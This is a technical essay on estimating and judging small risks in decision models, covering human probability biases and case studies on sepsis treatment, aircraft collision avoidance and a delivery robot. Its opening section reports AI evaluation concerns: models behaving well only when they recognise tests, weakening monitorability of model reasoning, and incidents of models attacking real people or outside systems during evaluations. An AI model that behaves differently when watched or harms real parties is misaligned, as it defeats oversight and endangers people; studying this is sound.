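The size of the error depends on which test runs the model recognises as tests. Suppose a model never causes harm when it recognises a test, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises 43% of test runs, spread evenly across scenarios, the true risk is 1.75 times the measured one, which is a small error compared with the others in such estimates. But scenarios that offer an obvious chance to do harm may be the easiest to recognise. If the model recognises 99% of the runs in such scenarios, the true risk is 100 times the measured one. If it recognises all of them, the test can't measure the risk in use, however many runs it includes.

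A model can therefore do well on a test either because its training improved or because it recognised the test, and only the first explanation predicts better behaviour in use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement of this kind between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagree on which explanation accounts for the better behaviour of newer models. Reading a model's written reasoning could help to decide between them, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some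 are weakening faster than the institute expected.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief about the environment therefore can't explain all of its behaviour.

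In four other incidents, the testers were wrong about the environment too. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet, and the models broke into outside systems. A risk calculation based on the testers' description would have put the probability of harming a real company at zero. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after these disclosures.

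## How people misjudge small probabilities

People supply many of the numbers in a decision model and decide what to do with the result. An engineer may have to estimate the fall rate because nobody kept a log. The owner decides how much risk to accept, and a manager approves the policy, often without asking for a calculation. All of them deal with probabilities of around 1% or less, which people tend to misjudge.

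A person's belief about a probability can differ from the weight they give it when making a choice. A manager may know that the stair policy ends in a fall on 1.1% of trips and still choose as if the figure were 4%. Psychologists call the 4% a decision weight. Another manager may notice only that a fall is possible and choose the same way at 1.1% as at 0.1%. A more accurate estimate would help someone with a mistaken belief, but it might not change what either manager does.

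### Beliefs about causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans die each year from each of about 40 causes. They told one group that car accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the other group that electrocution kills 1,000. The table gives the geometric mean of the answers for each of eight causes, so that a few extreme answers don't dominate.

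| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, group told about cars | Estimate, group told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

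Both groups generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the first group's estimates for the two differed by a factor of only 68.

The reference figure also affected the answers. The group that started from the larger number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, and its estimate for botulism was more than four times as high. An analyst who mentions a typical failure rate before asking an engineer for an estimate could easily shift that estimate in the same way.

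Some errors depended more on the particular cause of death than on its frequency. Tornadoes and lightning killed about the same number of people, but people's estimates for tornadoes were five to seven times as high. Lichtenstein and colleagues surveyed a local newspaper in which tornado deaths took up 153.5 column inches and lightning deaths less than one. But news coverage can't be the whole explanation. The newspaper had no reports of deaths from pregnancy, childbirth or abortion, and people's estimates for these were still almost three times what would be expected for a cause of that frequency.

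Instructions to avoid the biases didn't remove them. Asking people how many times more common one cause was than another produced more accurate answers than asking for direct estimates when the true ratio was at least ten to one, but less accurate answers when it was smaller. An engineer may therefore find it easier to estimate the ratio between the fall rates on the stairs and on a very safe route than to estimate either rate alone.

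### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Experts can disagree far more than the two groups in that study did. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a space shuttle flight would end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

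The estimates for the main engines varied just as much. Managers again said 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman started from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a new surprise is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting problems engineers already knew about.

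Past rocket flights also supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 flights with solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost the shuttle on two of them, or about 1 in 68.

The managers misread the evidence they had. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights without causing an accident, and the managers took those flights as proof that the seals were safe. In one case the gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

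The managers may not have believed their own figure. NASA had written that the probability of success for a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also suspected that the managers might be exaggerating for an audience. The episode is therefore weaker evidence than the 1978 study about how people perceive risk, but it gives analysts a reason to check whether a failure rate in a model is an estimate or a target.

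### How much a 1% loss weighs

In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman measured decision weights from people's choices. They had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between a gamble, such as a 1% chance of losing $200, and various sure amounts. From the point at which a student switched, they worked out which sure loss the student found as bad as the gamble. They then fitted this formula for the weight of a loss with probability p:

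w(p) = pᵟ / (pᵟ + (1 − p)ᵟ)^(1/δ), with δ = 0.69.

For a 1% chance of a loss, the numerator is 0.01 to the power 0.69, or 0.0417. The denominator is 1.051, so the weight is 0.0397, or about 4%. For gains, δ is 0.61, and a 1% chance has a weight of about 5.5%.

| Probability of the loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
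| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 77% | 0.9 |

Tversky and Kahneman consider the formula a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the first two rows are extrapolations. In their data, the typical student found a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14. Both amounts exceed the expected losses of $2 and $4, so the students gave the risk extra weight. The fitted model predicts about $5 and $10, which is too high for the first gamble and too low for the second.

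Those predictions also use a curve for how bad a loss feels. A loss of x dollars counts as 2.25 · x^0.88. The factor 2.25 reflects that losses matter more to people than gains of the same size. Because the exponent is below 1, a loss of $1,000 counts as less than ten times as bad as a loss of $100, which makes people a little more willing to gamble. For rare losses, the extra weight on the probability usually has a stronger effect. In gambles with at most a 10% chance of a loss, the students took the cautious option 80% of the time.

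For the delivery robot, the 1.1% risk of the stair policy would have a weight of 4.2%, and the 0.1% risk of the long route would have a weight of 0.8%. The weights would reduce the ratio between the two risks from eleven to about five, but increase the difference from 1.0 to 3.4 percentage points. With a penalty of 200 minutes for a fall, an owner who chose by these weights would count the extra risk as 6.8 minutes, more than the 2.8 minutes that the stairs save. The owner would therefore reject the planner's optimal policy, even if they accepted all of its probabilities and its penalty.

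In *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, Tversky and Wakker (1995) build a theory around a related pattern, in which an event has more impact when it makes an impossible outcome possible than when it makes a possible outcome more likely. In the 1992 formula, raising a risk from zero to 0.1% adds 0.84 points of weight, while raising it from 1.0% to 1.1% adds only 0.26. An owner may therefore pay about three times as much to eliminate a 0.1% risk as to reduce a 1.1% risk to 1.0%.

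### Is the extra weight a mistake?

Giving a small probability extra weight can be sensible when the figure may be wrong. For example, the formula of Ord and colleagues raises a tiny calculated risk to allow for a possible flaw in the argument behind it. Similarly, someone with only a vague idea of how many people die of botulism does well to guess closer to the figure for a typical cause of death. People who do this will overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, as the two groups did in 1978.

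This defence explains only part of the evidence. It doesn't explain why people thought tornadoes so much deadlier than lightning. The students in the 1992 experiment saw exact probabilities on a screen, so they had nothing to correct, though they may have applied a habit that serves them well elsewhere. With a model checker, the arithmetic can be exact while the inputs are uncertain. An analyst can include that uncertainty in the calculation, for example with an interval model, whereas if readers correct for it by feel, the size of the correction is unknown.

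High stakes and experience evidently don't stop people from overweighting small probabilities, so the effect isn't limited to students playing for small sums. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value. Experienced oil executives showed the same general pattern, although the executives' gains and losses were hypothetical. The Beijing bets involved only gains, and none had a probability below 5%.

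### Risks that people learn from experience

A parent who reads about a vaccine may learn that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. The child's doctor knows this figure too, but has vaccinated many children, probably without seeing a seizure. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen one. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues use this example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* to suggest why doctors and patients may disagree even when they have the same statistics.

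They tested the idea in 2004 with 100 students in Israel. Half read the probabilities of each gamble. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to see what each paid before making one choice for real money. Four of the six problems offered a choice between a gamble and a sure amount.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Took the gamble after reading | Took the gamble after sampling |
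|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 | 72% | 44% |

The third row is the closest to a harmful state. Twice as many people accepted the risk of a rare large loss when they had learned about it by pressing buttons as when they had read the probabilities. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction that Hertwig and colleagues had predicted. People chose as if rare events were more likely than they were after reading the probabilities, and less likely after sampling.

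Much of the difference comes from small samples. People pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 people who sampled never saw the prize. Over all the problems, 78% of people saw the rare event less often than expected. Small samples show a rare event at the right rate on average, but more of them show it too rarely than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of an event, about 392 of them see it fewer than the expected two times and about 323 see it more than twice.

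The same thing happens to someone who watches the robot. After 50 trips under the stair policy, an observer has a 58% chance of having seen no falls. An observer who has seen exactly one would estimate the risk at 2% per trip, nearly twice the true figure. Most observers will therefore think the robot is safer than it is, and a few will think it is much more dangerous.

Researchers disagree about whether sampling error explains the whole gap. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) report that Fox and Hadar attribute the gap to sampling error, but argue that this doesn't fully explain it. The 2004 data give Fox and Hadar some support. People who saw a rare gain at least as often as expected chose the option offering it 58% of the time, almost the same as the 59% average among people who read about the three options with such a gain. But the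 comparison doesn't settle the question, because the first group includes people who saw the gain more often than expected and should therefore have chosen that option more.

The right correction depends on whether sampling error is the whole explanation. If it is, experienced staff need only see the full statistics. If experience also reduces the weight that people give to a known risk, staff may agree with the statistics and still act as if a fall won't happen. Hertwig and colleagues cite evidence that doctors use base rates well when they learn them from their own practice, but not when they receive the same kind of information as numbers.

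### When all tiny risks look alike

The smallest probability in the 2004 study was 2.5%, and the risks in a safety analysis are often far smaller. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand, and offered them two options. The riskier one paid more but carried a chance of roughly one in a thousand of losing everything. The other option was safe for some participants, while for the rest it carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything, a fifteenth of the riskier option's chance.

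Slightly more people chose the alternative over the riskier option when the alternative was completely safe, but a clear majority switched to the riskier option when the alternative carried the tiny risk. The expected values followed the same pattern in both versions, so people seem to have noticed whether a risk was present but not how large it was. The number of points they could lose made no detectable difference.

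Choosing the riskier option was reasonable for people with fewer than 5,000 points, because it had the higher expected value for them. Perfors and Van Dam therefore ran a second experiment with 485 people and made the risks about ten times larger, so that the less risky option was much better for everyone. When both options were risky, a small majority still chose the riskier one.

Perfors and Van Dam also asked people to choose a policy for 2,000 plays, which is close to what someone does when approving a robot. Over that many plays, a 1 in 10,000 risk on each play gives an 18% chance of losing everything at least once, and a risk fifteen times as large gives a 95% chance. People were somewhat more cautious than for a single play, but they evidently didn't work out how the risk accumulates. In the first experiment, slightly more of those who stuck to one option chose the riskier one, although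 simulations showed that it would leave them with about 3,000 fewer points.

The most anyone could lose was a 70-cent starting bonus. A real disaster might have made people look harder at the numbers, but it might also have made them think only about the disaster. Even so, choices between risks like 1 in 10,000 and 15 in 10,000 are common in safety work, where there is often no completely safe option.

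### The black swan hypothesis

Misjudged probabilities can also be part of a decision model. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that black swans, rare disasters that take people by surprise, can occur in an unchanging world if people misperceive both how likely an event is and how bad it is. Such surprises are usually explained by a change in the world.

One account of this misjudgment uses three decision models with the same states and actions. The first describes the real world. The second describes the world as a person perceives it, with one function distorting the rewards and another distorting how often each combination of state and action occurs. The third is the model the person estimates from experience of the perceived world. A black swan is a combination of state and action that has a small positive probability but that the person treats as impossible,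 and whose loss the person greatly underestimates.

Under one theorem, distortion doesn't matter for a single step, because the best action is the same in the distorted model as in the real one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a short horizon may reduce the influence of irrationality. Their own insurance example, in which a person can pay a premium of 15 or accept a 1% chance of losing 1,000, is a good test of this. The expected loss without insurance is 10, so a person who minimises expected loss should decline the insurance, but Lee and colleagues expect most people to buy it.

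The 1992 formulas also predict that people would pay. The premium feels like 2.25 · 15^0.88, or about 24. The loss of 1,000 feels like 982, and with a weight of 3.97% it counts as about 39, which is more than the premium. With the true probability of 1%, it would count as only about 10, and the person would refuse. The distorted probability therefore reverses this one-time decision.

The theorem doesn't lead to this conclusion because its proof contains no probabilities. The proof gives each action one fixed reward and relies on the fact that distortion never changes which of two rewards is larger. If the reward for going without insurance is the average, −10, the theorem implies that nobody would pay 15 for insurance, which contradicts the example. If chance decides between 0 and −1,000 after the choice, the example has two steps and three states in Lee and colleagues' setup, and the theorem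 no longer applies. Lee and colleagues also prove that distortion can change the best policy in that case. The first theorem is correct, but it covers only choices without risk, so it gives no reason to trust people's judgement about a single risky decision.

Another problem with their definition of distorted probabilities is that it gives rare losses too little weight, whereas Tversky and Kahneman found that people give them too much. If a 1% chance counts as rare, the definition implies that nobody would buy the insurance. The loss of 1,000 is 67 times the premium and, under their assumptions about losses, feels at most 67 times as bad. With a weight below 1%, it counts for less than two-thirds as much as the premium.

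Underweighting fits risks that people learn from experience. The 18 people who never saw the prize of 32 had no reason to think it existed, and someone who had never seen a loss would be in the same position. The hypothesis is more plausible for an operator who has watched a robot for a month than for an owner who has just read a report about it. In one of the paper's cases, the planners seem to have overlooked a possibility altogether, which is different from underweighting it. Victor Prather drowned in 1961 after a high-altitude balloon test of a NASA space suit, because he had opened his faceplate and the suit filled with water. The first remedy in such a case would be a better list of harmful states.

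Lee and colleagues also show that more data can't correct a distorted perception, because the person's estimates converge to the values in the perceived world. For example, if staff record a fall only when the robot breaks, a million trips will give a precise estimate of the wrong rate. The paper gives a lower bound on the remaining error, but the bound is above zero only if, among other conditions, losses less than half as large as the worst possible one can count as black swans.

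A further result is supposed to give the number of steps after which a person has at least a given probability of meeting a black swan. This probability is a reach probability with a limited horizon. The formula as printed is wrong. With a 1% chance at each step and a target of 50%, it gives a minimum of −388 steps, which would mean that a single step is enough. The correct number is 69, because the probability of meeting no black swan in 69 steps is 0.99⁶⁹, which is just under 0.5.

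Their theorem for models with only two states is more useful here. If the only reward comes at the end and there are two possible outcomes, distorted probabilities don't change the best policy, because the more likely outcome still seems more likely. Similarly, an owner who cares only about falls will still rank the long route above the stairs if distortion turns risks of 0.1% and 1.1% into 0.8% and 4.2%. The distortion matters once the owner has to weigh the difference in risk against time or money. People can therefore use reach probabilities to rank policies even if they would make poor trade-offs with them.

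### Consequences for a decision model

An engineer who supplies probabilities from memory should give counts instead of a rate. If the true fall rate is 1% per crossing, there is a 61% chance of seeing no falls in 50 crossings. If the engineer then enters a rate of zero, falls drop out of the model and the calculated risk is zero. "No falls in 50 crossings" is much more informative, because it is compatible with a fall rate of up to about 6%. For harms that are often in the news, people are more likely to overestimate the probability. The analyst should collect all the estimates before showing anyone a reference figure.

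Penalties can be distorted too. Suppose the designer asks how many minutes of delay the owner would accept to avoid a 1% risk of a fall, and multiplies the answer by 100 to get the penalty. According to the 1992 formulas, an owner for whom a fall is as bad as a 200-minute delay would accept about 5.1 minutes, which makes the penalty 510. That is above the threshold of 280, so the planner would choose the long route instead of the stairs. It would be better to ask how long a delay would be as bad as a fall that is sure to happen, because the answer wouldn't depend on how the owner weighs a small probability.

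People who set an acceptable limit by intuition may insist on zero risk when a completely safe option exists, and give up too much to get it. If no such option exists, they may hardly distinguish between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 15 in 10,000. Both problems are easier to see if the analyst states the risk for the whole period of use, such as 2,000 trips.

A manager who approves a policy without any calculation usually relies on demonstrations. The stair policy has an 80% chance of completing 20 demonstrations without a fall. A colleague who has read only that the chance of a fall is 1.1% per trip may find the same robot too dangerous, and neither can tell from their own reaction who is closer to the truth. The analyst can give both of them the expected number of falls per thousand trips by each route and the time the stairs would save.

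## Using the probability to test a decision model

An analyst who finds that a policy causes harm on 1.1% of trips still has to decide whether that is too often. If it is, the cause could be the policy, the model behind it, or a situation that no policy could make safe. The analyst can't tell which from the probability alone, but can often find out by comparing it with a few other figures.

### The procedure

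1. List the harmful states and have the owner set a limit on the probability of reaching them over a stated exposure. This comes first because people can easily find reasons for a limit that a finished policy already meets.
2. Calculate Pmin, Pmax and the policy's own reach probability, all from the same start and over the same horizon.
3. Calculate the reach probability of a policy that is already in use and compare it with the rate of harm in the records.
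4. Compare the new policy's risk with the limit, and look up any odd result in the table.

| Result | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The policy's risk is far above Pmin | The penalties or the training |
| Pmin is above the limit | The starting situation, or an action missing from the model |
| Pmax is close to zero | A route to harm missing from the model |
| The calculated rate differs from the recorded one | The transition probabilities, the variables or the records |

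When a policy's risk is far above Pmin, the analyst can find out why by solving the model exactly for the policy with the best expected reward. If this optimal policy is just as risky, the penalties allow the harm. If it is much safer, the training stopped too early or went wrong. This works only if the model is small enough to solve exactly.

Pmax is the highest probability of reaching the harmful state under any policy, including one designed to cause harm, so a value near zero may mean that the model leaves out ways harm can happen. For example, if a robot that drives through a crowd at full speed never injures anyone in the model, then the model has no transition from driving to injury.

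For the delivery robot, suppose the owner sets a limit of 0.5% per trip. Pmin is 0.1%, so some policy meets the limit, but the planner has chosen the stair policy, whose risk of 1.1% equals Pmax, the highest of any policy. Training can't be the cause because the policy is exactly optimal. The owner's penalty and limit therefore conflict, and the owner has to decide which to change. With a penalty of 200, the stairs are worth the extra falls on every trip, while a limit of 0.5% rules out always taking them.

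Suppose also that the robot has made 2,000 trips by the stairs and fallen 41 times. The model predicts about 22 falls. If the model were right, the chance of 41 or more would be about one in 5,000, so the fall rate per crossing is probably nearer 1.9% than 1%. With that rate in the model, the long route is optimal even with a penalty of 200, so correcting the transition probability also resolves the conflict.

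### A treatment policy for sepsis

In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) turned the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients into a decision model for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each step covers four hours, and the 25 actions combine five doses of fluid with five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. The only reward is 1 for a patient who survives, so the expected reward equals the probability of survival, and the optimal policy is also the safest.

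Gross added a starting state, which brought the total to 717, and used Storm to calculate the highest and lowest survival rates any policy could achieve. The table combines these rates with the figures from Choudhary and colleagues.

| Policy | Survival | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 87.5% | 11.0 |
| Gross's trained network | 87.5% | n/a |
| Clinicians' policy, in the model | 78% | 9.2 |
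| Random treatment, in the model | 78% | 9.5 |
| Patients in the records | 77% | 13.3 |
| Worst possible | 63.3% | n/a |

The trained network does as well as any policy can, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the network learned answers it was given. Gross first trained it to copy the optimal policy that Storm had found. During later training, a program replaced every non-optimal action with an optimal one. Without such help, the five standard learning algorithms that Choudhary and colleagues tried reached survival rates between 79% and 86%, after at least 100,000 simulated patients each.

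Gross also removed the network's inputs one at a time and recalculated the survival rate. The largest drop came from removing the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. A second test ranked this input as the most important in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the network mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. A simpler explanation may be that the network uses the previous dose as a label to tell the states apart, since it only ever receives one fixed description of each state. Either way, it might treat real patients badly, and its survival rate in the model would not show this.

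The model gives the clinicians' policy a survival rate of 78%, close to the recorded 77%, but this is a weak test because the model's transitions and the policy both come from the same counts. If the model had kept every state and treatment, its survival rate and average number of steps would automatically equal the recorded ones. But the model averages 9.2 steps, or about 37 hours, while the records average 13.3, or about 53 hours. The gap probably arises because Choudhary and colleagues removed treatments that doctors had rarely given in a particular state. A stronger test would use patients whose records did not go into the model.

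Random treatment does as well as the clinicians for a related reason. When a policy picks one of the removed treatments, the model substitutes a random choice among the common ones, so a random policy only gives patients treatments that doctors often gave to people in a similar condition. This substitution also makes the worst case too mild. A survival rate of 63.3% is the worst a policy could achieve with common treatments, and a policy free to give any dose could do more damage. For example, Choudhary and colleagues warn that abrupt changes in the dose of blood-pressure drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the policy may not account for this danger because it is based only on the patient's current state.

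The 9.5-point gap between the clinicians and the optimal policy may also be partly due to luck. Some treatments have little more than 20 recorded cases in a given state, and the planner tends to select those whose patients happened to do well.

Gross also calculated how often patients reach a dangerous condition under the policy that best avoids it. At least 44.3% reach an organ-failure score in the top quarter, and at least 52.7% reach low blood pressure. Gross calls these conditions largely unavoidable, but the percentages include patients who already had them on admission. The starting state spreads patients over the conditions in which they were admitted, and the property "F high score" is already true for someone who arrives with a high score. If 35% of patients arrived with one, another 9.3% of all patients would develop one under the best policy, which is 14% of those who arrived without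 it. A hospital would want to know the 14%, and the analyst can calculate it by starting only from the admission states without a high score.

Both papers say that nobody should use the model to guide treatment.

### Collision advice for aircraft

The ACAS X system advises pilots to climb or descend when a collision may be less than 40 seconds away. It looks up its advice in a table that a planner calculated from a decision model, which penalizes near-collisions, alerts and changes of advice. To check the design, *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) rebuilt an earlier published version of the table, which has about 4.8 million states.

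The harmful state is a near-collision, in which two planes pass at the same horizontal position and within 100 feet of each other in height. From the worst starting position, its probability was about 1 in 1,400. Counting only runs in which the pilot followed every advisory immediately, it was about 1 in 43 million. The second figure may be several times too low for a pilot who always responds immediately, because excluding slow responses also removes most of the runs with several advisories, which tend to be the difficult ones. Even so, most of the risk clearly depends on how the pilot responds.

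In the model, a pilot who is not yet following a new advisory starts following it with probability 1/6 each second, or 1/5 for a stronger advisory. An error in these numbers could change the result more than most changes to the table. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues write that existing methods for validating such systems account only to a limited extent for variation between pilots and noise in the input signals.

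Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also found that the table gives no advisory when two planes are flying level at almost the same height and are only seconds apart. The probability of reaching a state where a near-collision is likely and the system gives no advisory was at most 0.3% from any starting position, although the gap looks alarming on a chart of the policy. They attribute the gap to the costs.

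The penalties in the model may explain another fault, in which the system gives an advisory, withdraws it and then gives a new one. Changing directly from "climb" to "descend" incurs a reversal penalty. Switching the advisory off earns a small reward, and switching on a new one incurs a smaller penalty than a reversal. The planner may therefore switch the advisory off for a second in between because this lowers the total penalty.

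The clearest evidence about the objective came from an attempt to improve the table. When the planner used a finer grid of heights and climb rates with the same costs, it produced tables with a better expected score and fewer alerts, but a significantly higher probability of a near-collision. The finer grid had helped the planner find a better trade-off under those costs, but that trade-off was more dangerous.

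Von Essen and Giannakopoulou set a target for each quantity, such as the probability of a near-collision and the number of alerts, instead of guessing new costs. Their program tries different costs until it finds a table that meets all the targets or proves that none exists. On a fine grid, one table found this way had a near-collision probability of 2.3 in 10,000, compared with 2.9 for the original, but led to about 1% more alerts.

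The grid also affects the result. For the original table, the calculated probability was 4.9 in 10,000 on a coarser grid and 2.9 in 10,000 on the fine one. Simulating nearly 39 million encounters without a grid gave about 2.5 in 10,000. The simulation used the same equations for planes and pilots, so it can reveal errors caused by the grid but not errors in the assumptions about pilots. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016) later calculated such probabilities, and the most likely sequences of events leading to each outcome, for every state in a model of ACAS X.

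### Platelet stocks and networks written by language models

Donated platelets keep for only about five days, so a blood bank wastes some if it orders too many and may run out if it orders too few. Gross's platelet study used COOL-MC to check a trained ordering policy. Under this policy, the probability of running out within 200 steps, or 100 days, was 2.9%, compared with about 3 in 10 billion under the best possible policy.

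A gap that large suggests a problem with the penalties or the training, but the study does not separate the two. To do so, an analyst would need the reach probability of the policy that is exactly optimal under these penalties. The penalties depend on how many units are short or wasted, so they don't directly punish an empty store. The study also found that about half of the shortages occurred when one day's demand emptied a store that had never been low.

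A policy can also pass a check on one property and fail completely on another. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes small neural networks whose weights two language models wrote directly, without training. All 18 networks reached the best possible probability of completing their task. Six of them controlled a taxi that had to complete two jobs. In a model extended to three jobs, two of the six never completed the third. Two also always broke an added rule against carrying a passenger with less than four units of fuel.

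How often a network chose an optimal action was a poor measure of its risk. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states, yet always completed both jobs, because they made their mistakes in states that didn't affect the outcome. In a separate run for the fuel rule, the language model corrected its network until 98.4% of the actions were optimal, but the probability of obeying the rule fell from 1 to 0. The model repaired the network in one round after Gross gave it the result from Storm.

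### Where a limit comes from

Regulators usually state limits as a risk of death per year or per hour. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 per year is intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for the public. It regards 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk has to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable.

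To apply such a limit to the robot, the analyst must work out how often a fall would kill someone. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips a year, a caretaker is close enough to be hit in 1% of falls, and 1% of those falls kill the caretaker. With 11 falls a year on the stairs, the caretaker's annual risk of death is about 1 in 900, which is intolerable. With one fall a year on the long route, the risk is 1 in 10,000, which is tolerable for a worker, but the owner would still have to look for reasonable ways to lower it.

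Certification guidance for large aircraft sets a much stricter target. Each type of catastrophic system failure should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Serious accidents happened about once in a million hours, and about a tenth of them involved the aircraft's systems. Regulators divided that share among roughly 100 possible catastrophic failures. If one of these failures occurred at the maximum allowed rate, a fleet of 1,000 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have about a 9% chance of experiencing it over 30 years.

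The ACAS X figures can't be compared directly with this target, because they are probabilities per encounter, and the encounters were chosen to make a collision likely. If a plane had such an encounter once in 100,000 hours, a risk of 2.5 in 10,000 per encounter would be 2.5 in a billion per hour.

People can make a policy pass by calculating the probability over a short enough period. Gross uses a 5% limit on running out of platelets within 200 steps as an example, and the trained policy meets it, with a probability of 2.9%. If the risk stays constant, the probability over a year is about 10%, so the policy would fail a yearly limit of 5%. A more basic objection is that a limit gives nobody a reason to improve a policy that already meets it. The platelet policy passes even though its risk is about 90 million times the lowest possible one. A duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable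 deals with this objection.

Another objection is that a limit ignores the benefit of taking the risk. No treatment policy for sepsis can bring the probability of death in the model below 12.5%, so a limit of 10% would rule out treating anyone, although untreated patients would presumably do worse. A sensible limit in medicine is relative to the best alternative. A sharp limit also suggests more precision than the data allow. Given the 300 crossings, the stair policy's risk could be anywhere from 0.2% to 3.2%, so an estimate of 0.49% would be very weak evidence that the policy meets a limit of 0.5%. The analyst should compare the upper end of the range with the limit.

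### After a failed check

To repair a policy, a designer needs to know which decisions cause the excess risk. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) first steer simulations towards harm until they find an unsafe run. They then check its states from last to first to find the fault, the decision after which safety was no longer guaranteed. They can also test whether changing a single decision per run would be enough.

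Their method ignores probabilities, so it would find no fault in the robot's policy, since no route is completely safe. A version with probabilities uses the risk of an action, meaning the probability of harm if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. If every run ends, the excess risk of a policy splits up exactly:

Reach(s₀, π) − Pmin(s₀) = Σ N(s, a) · [risk(s, a) − Pmin(s)],

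where the sum runs over all states and actions, and N(s, a) is the average number of times per run that the policy takes action a in state s. The stair policy heads for the stairs 1.099 times per trip. That action has a risk of 1.009%, compared with a Pmin of 0.1% at the depot. The product is 1.099 · 0.909, or 1.0 percentage points, which is the whole excess. Crossing the stairs adds nothing, because at the stairhead the robot has no alternative.

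The designer can then raise the penalty above 280, which works in this building but perhaps not in the next. Another option is to put the limit into the planning problem as a constraint. Let y be the average number of times per trip that the robot heads for the stairs, and z the number of times it takes the long route. The planner solves this linear program:

minimise 5z + 2y, subject to
z + y = 1 + 0.09y
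0.001z + 0.01y ≤ 0.005

The equation counts departures from the depot, one at the start and one after each failed crossing. The inequality is the limit on falls. The solution is y = 0.44 and z = 0.60, so the robot should take the stairs on 42% of its visits to the depot. This policy has the same risk and the same average time, 3.9 minutes, as choosing the stairs at random for 40% of trips. If no policy can meet the limit, the designer learns this immediately because the program has no solution.

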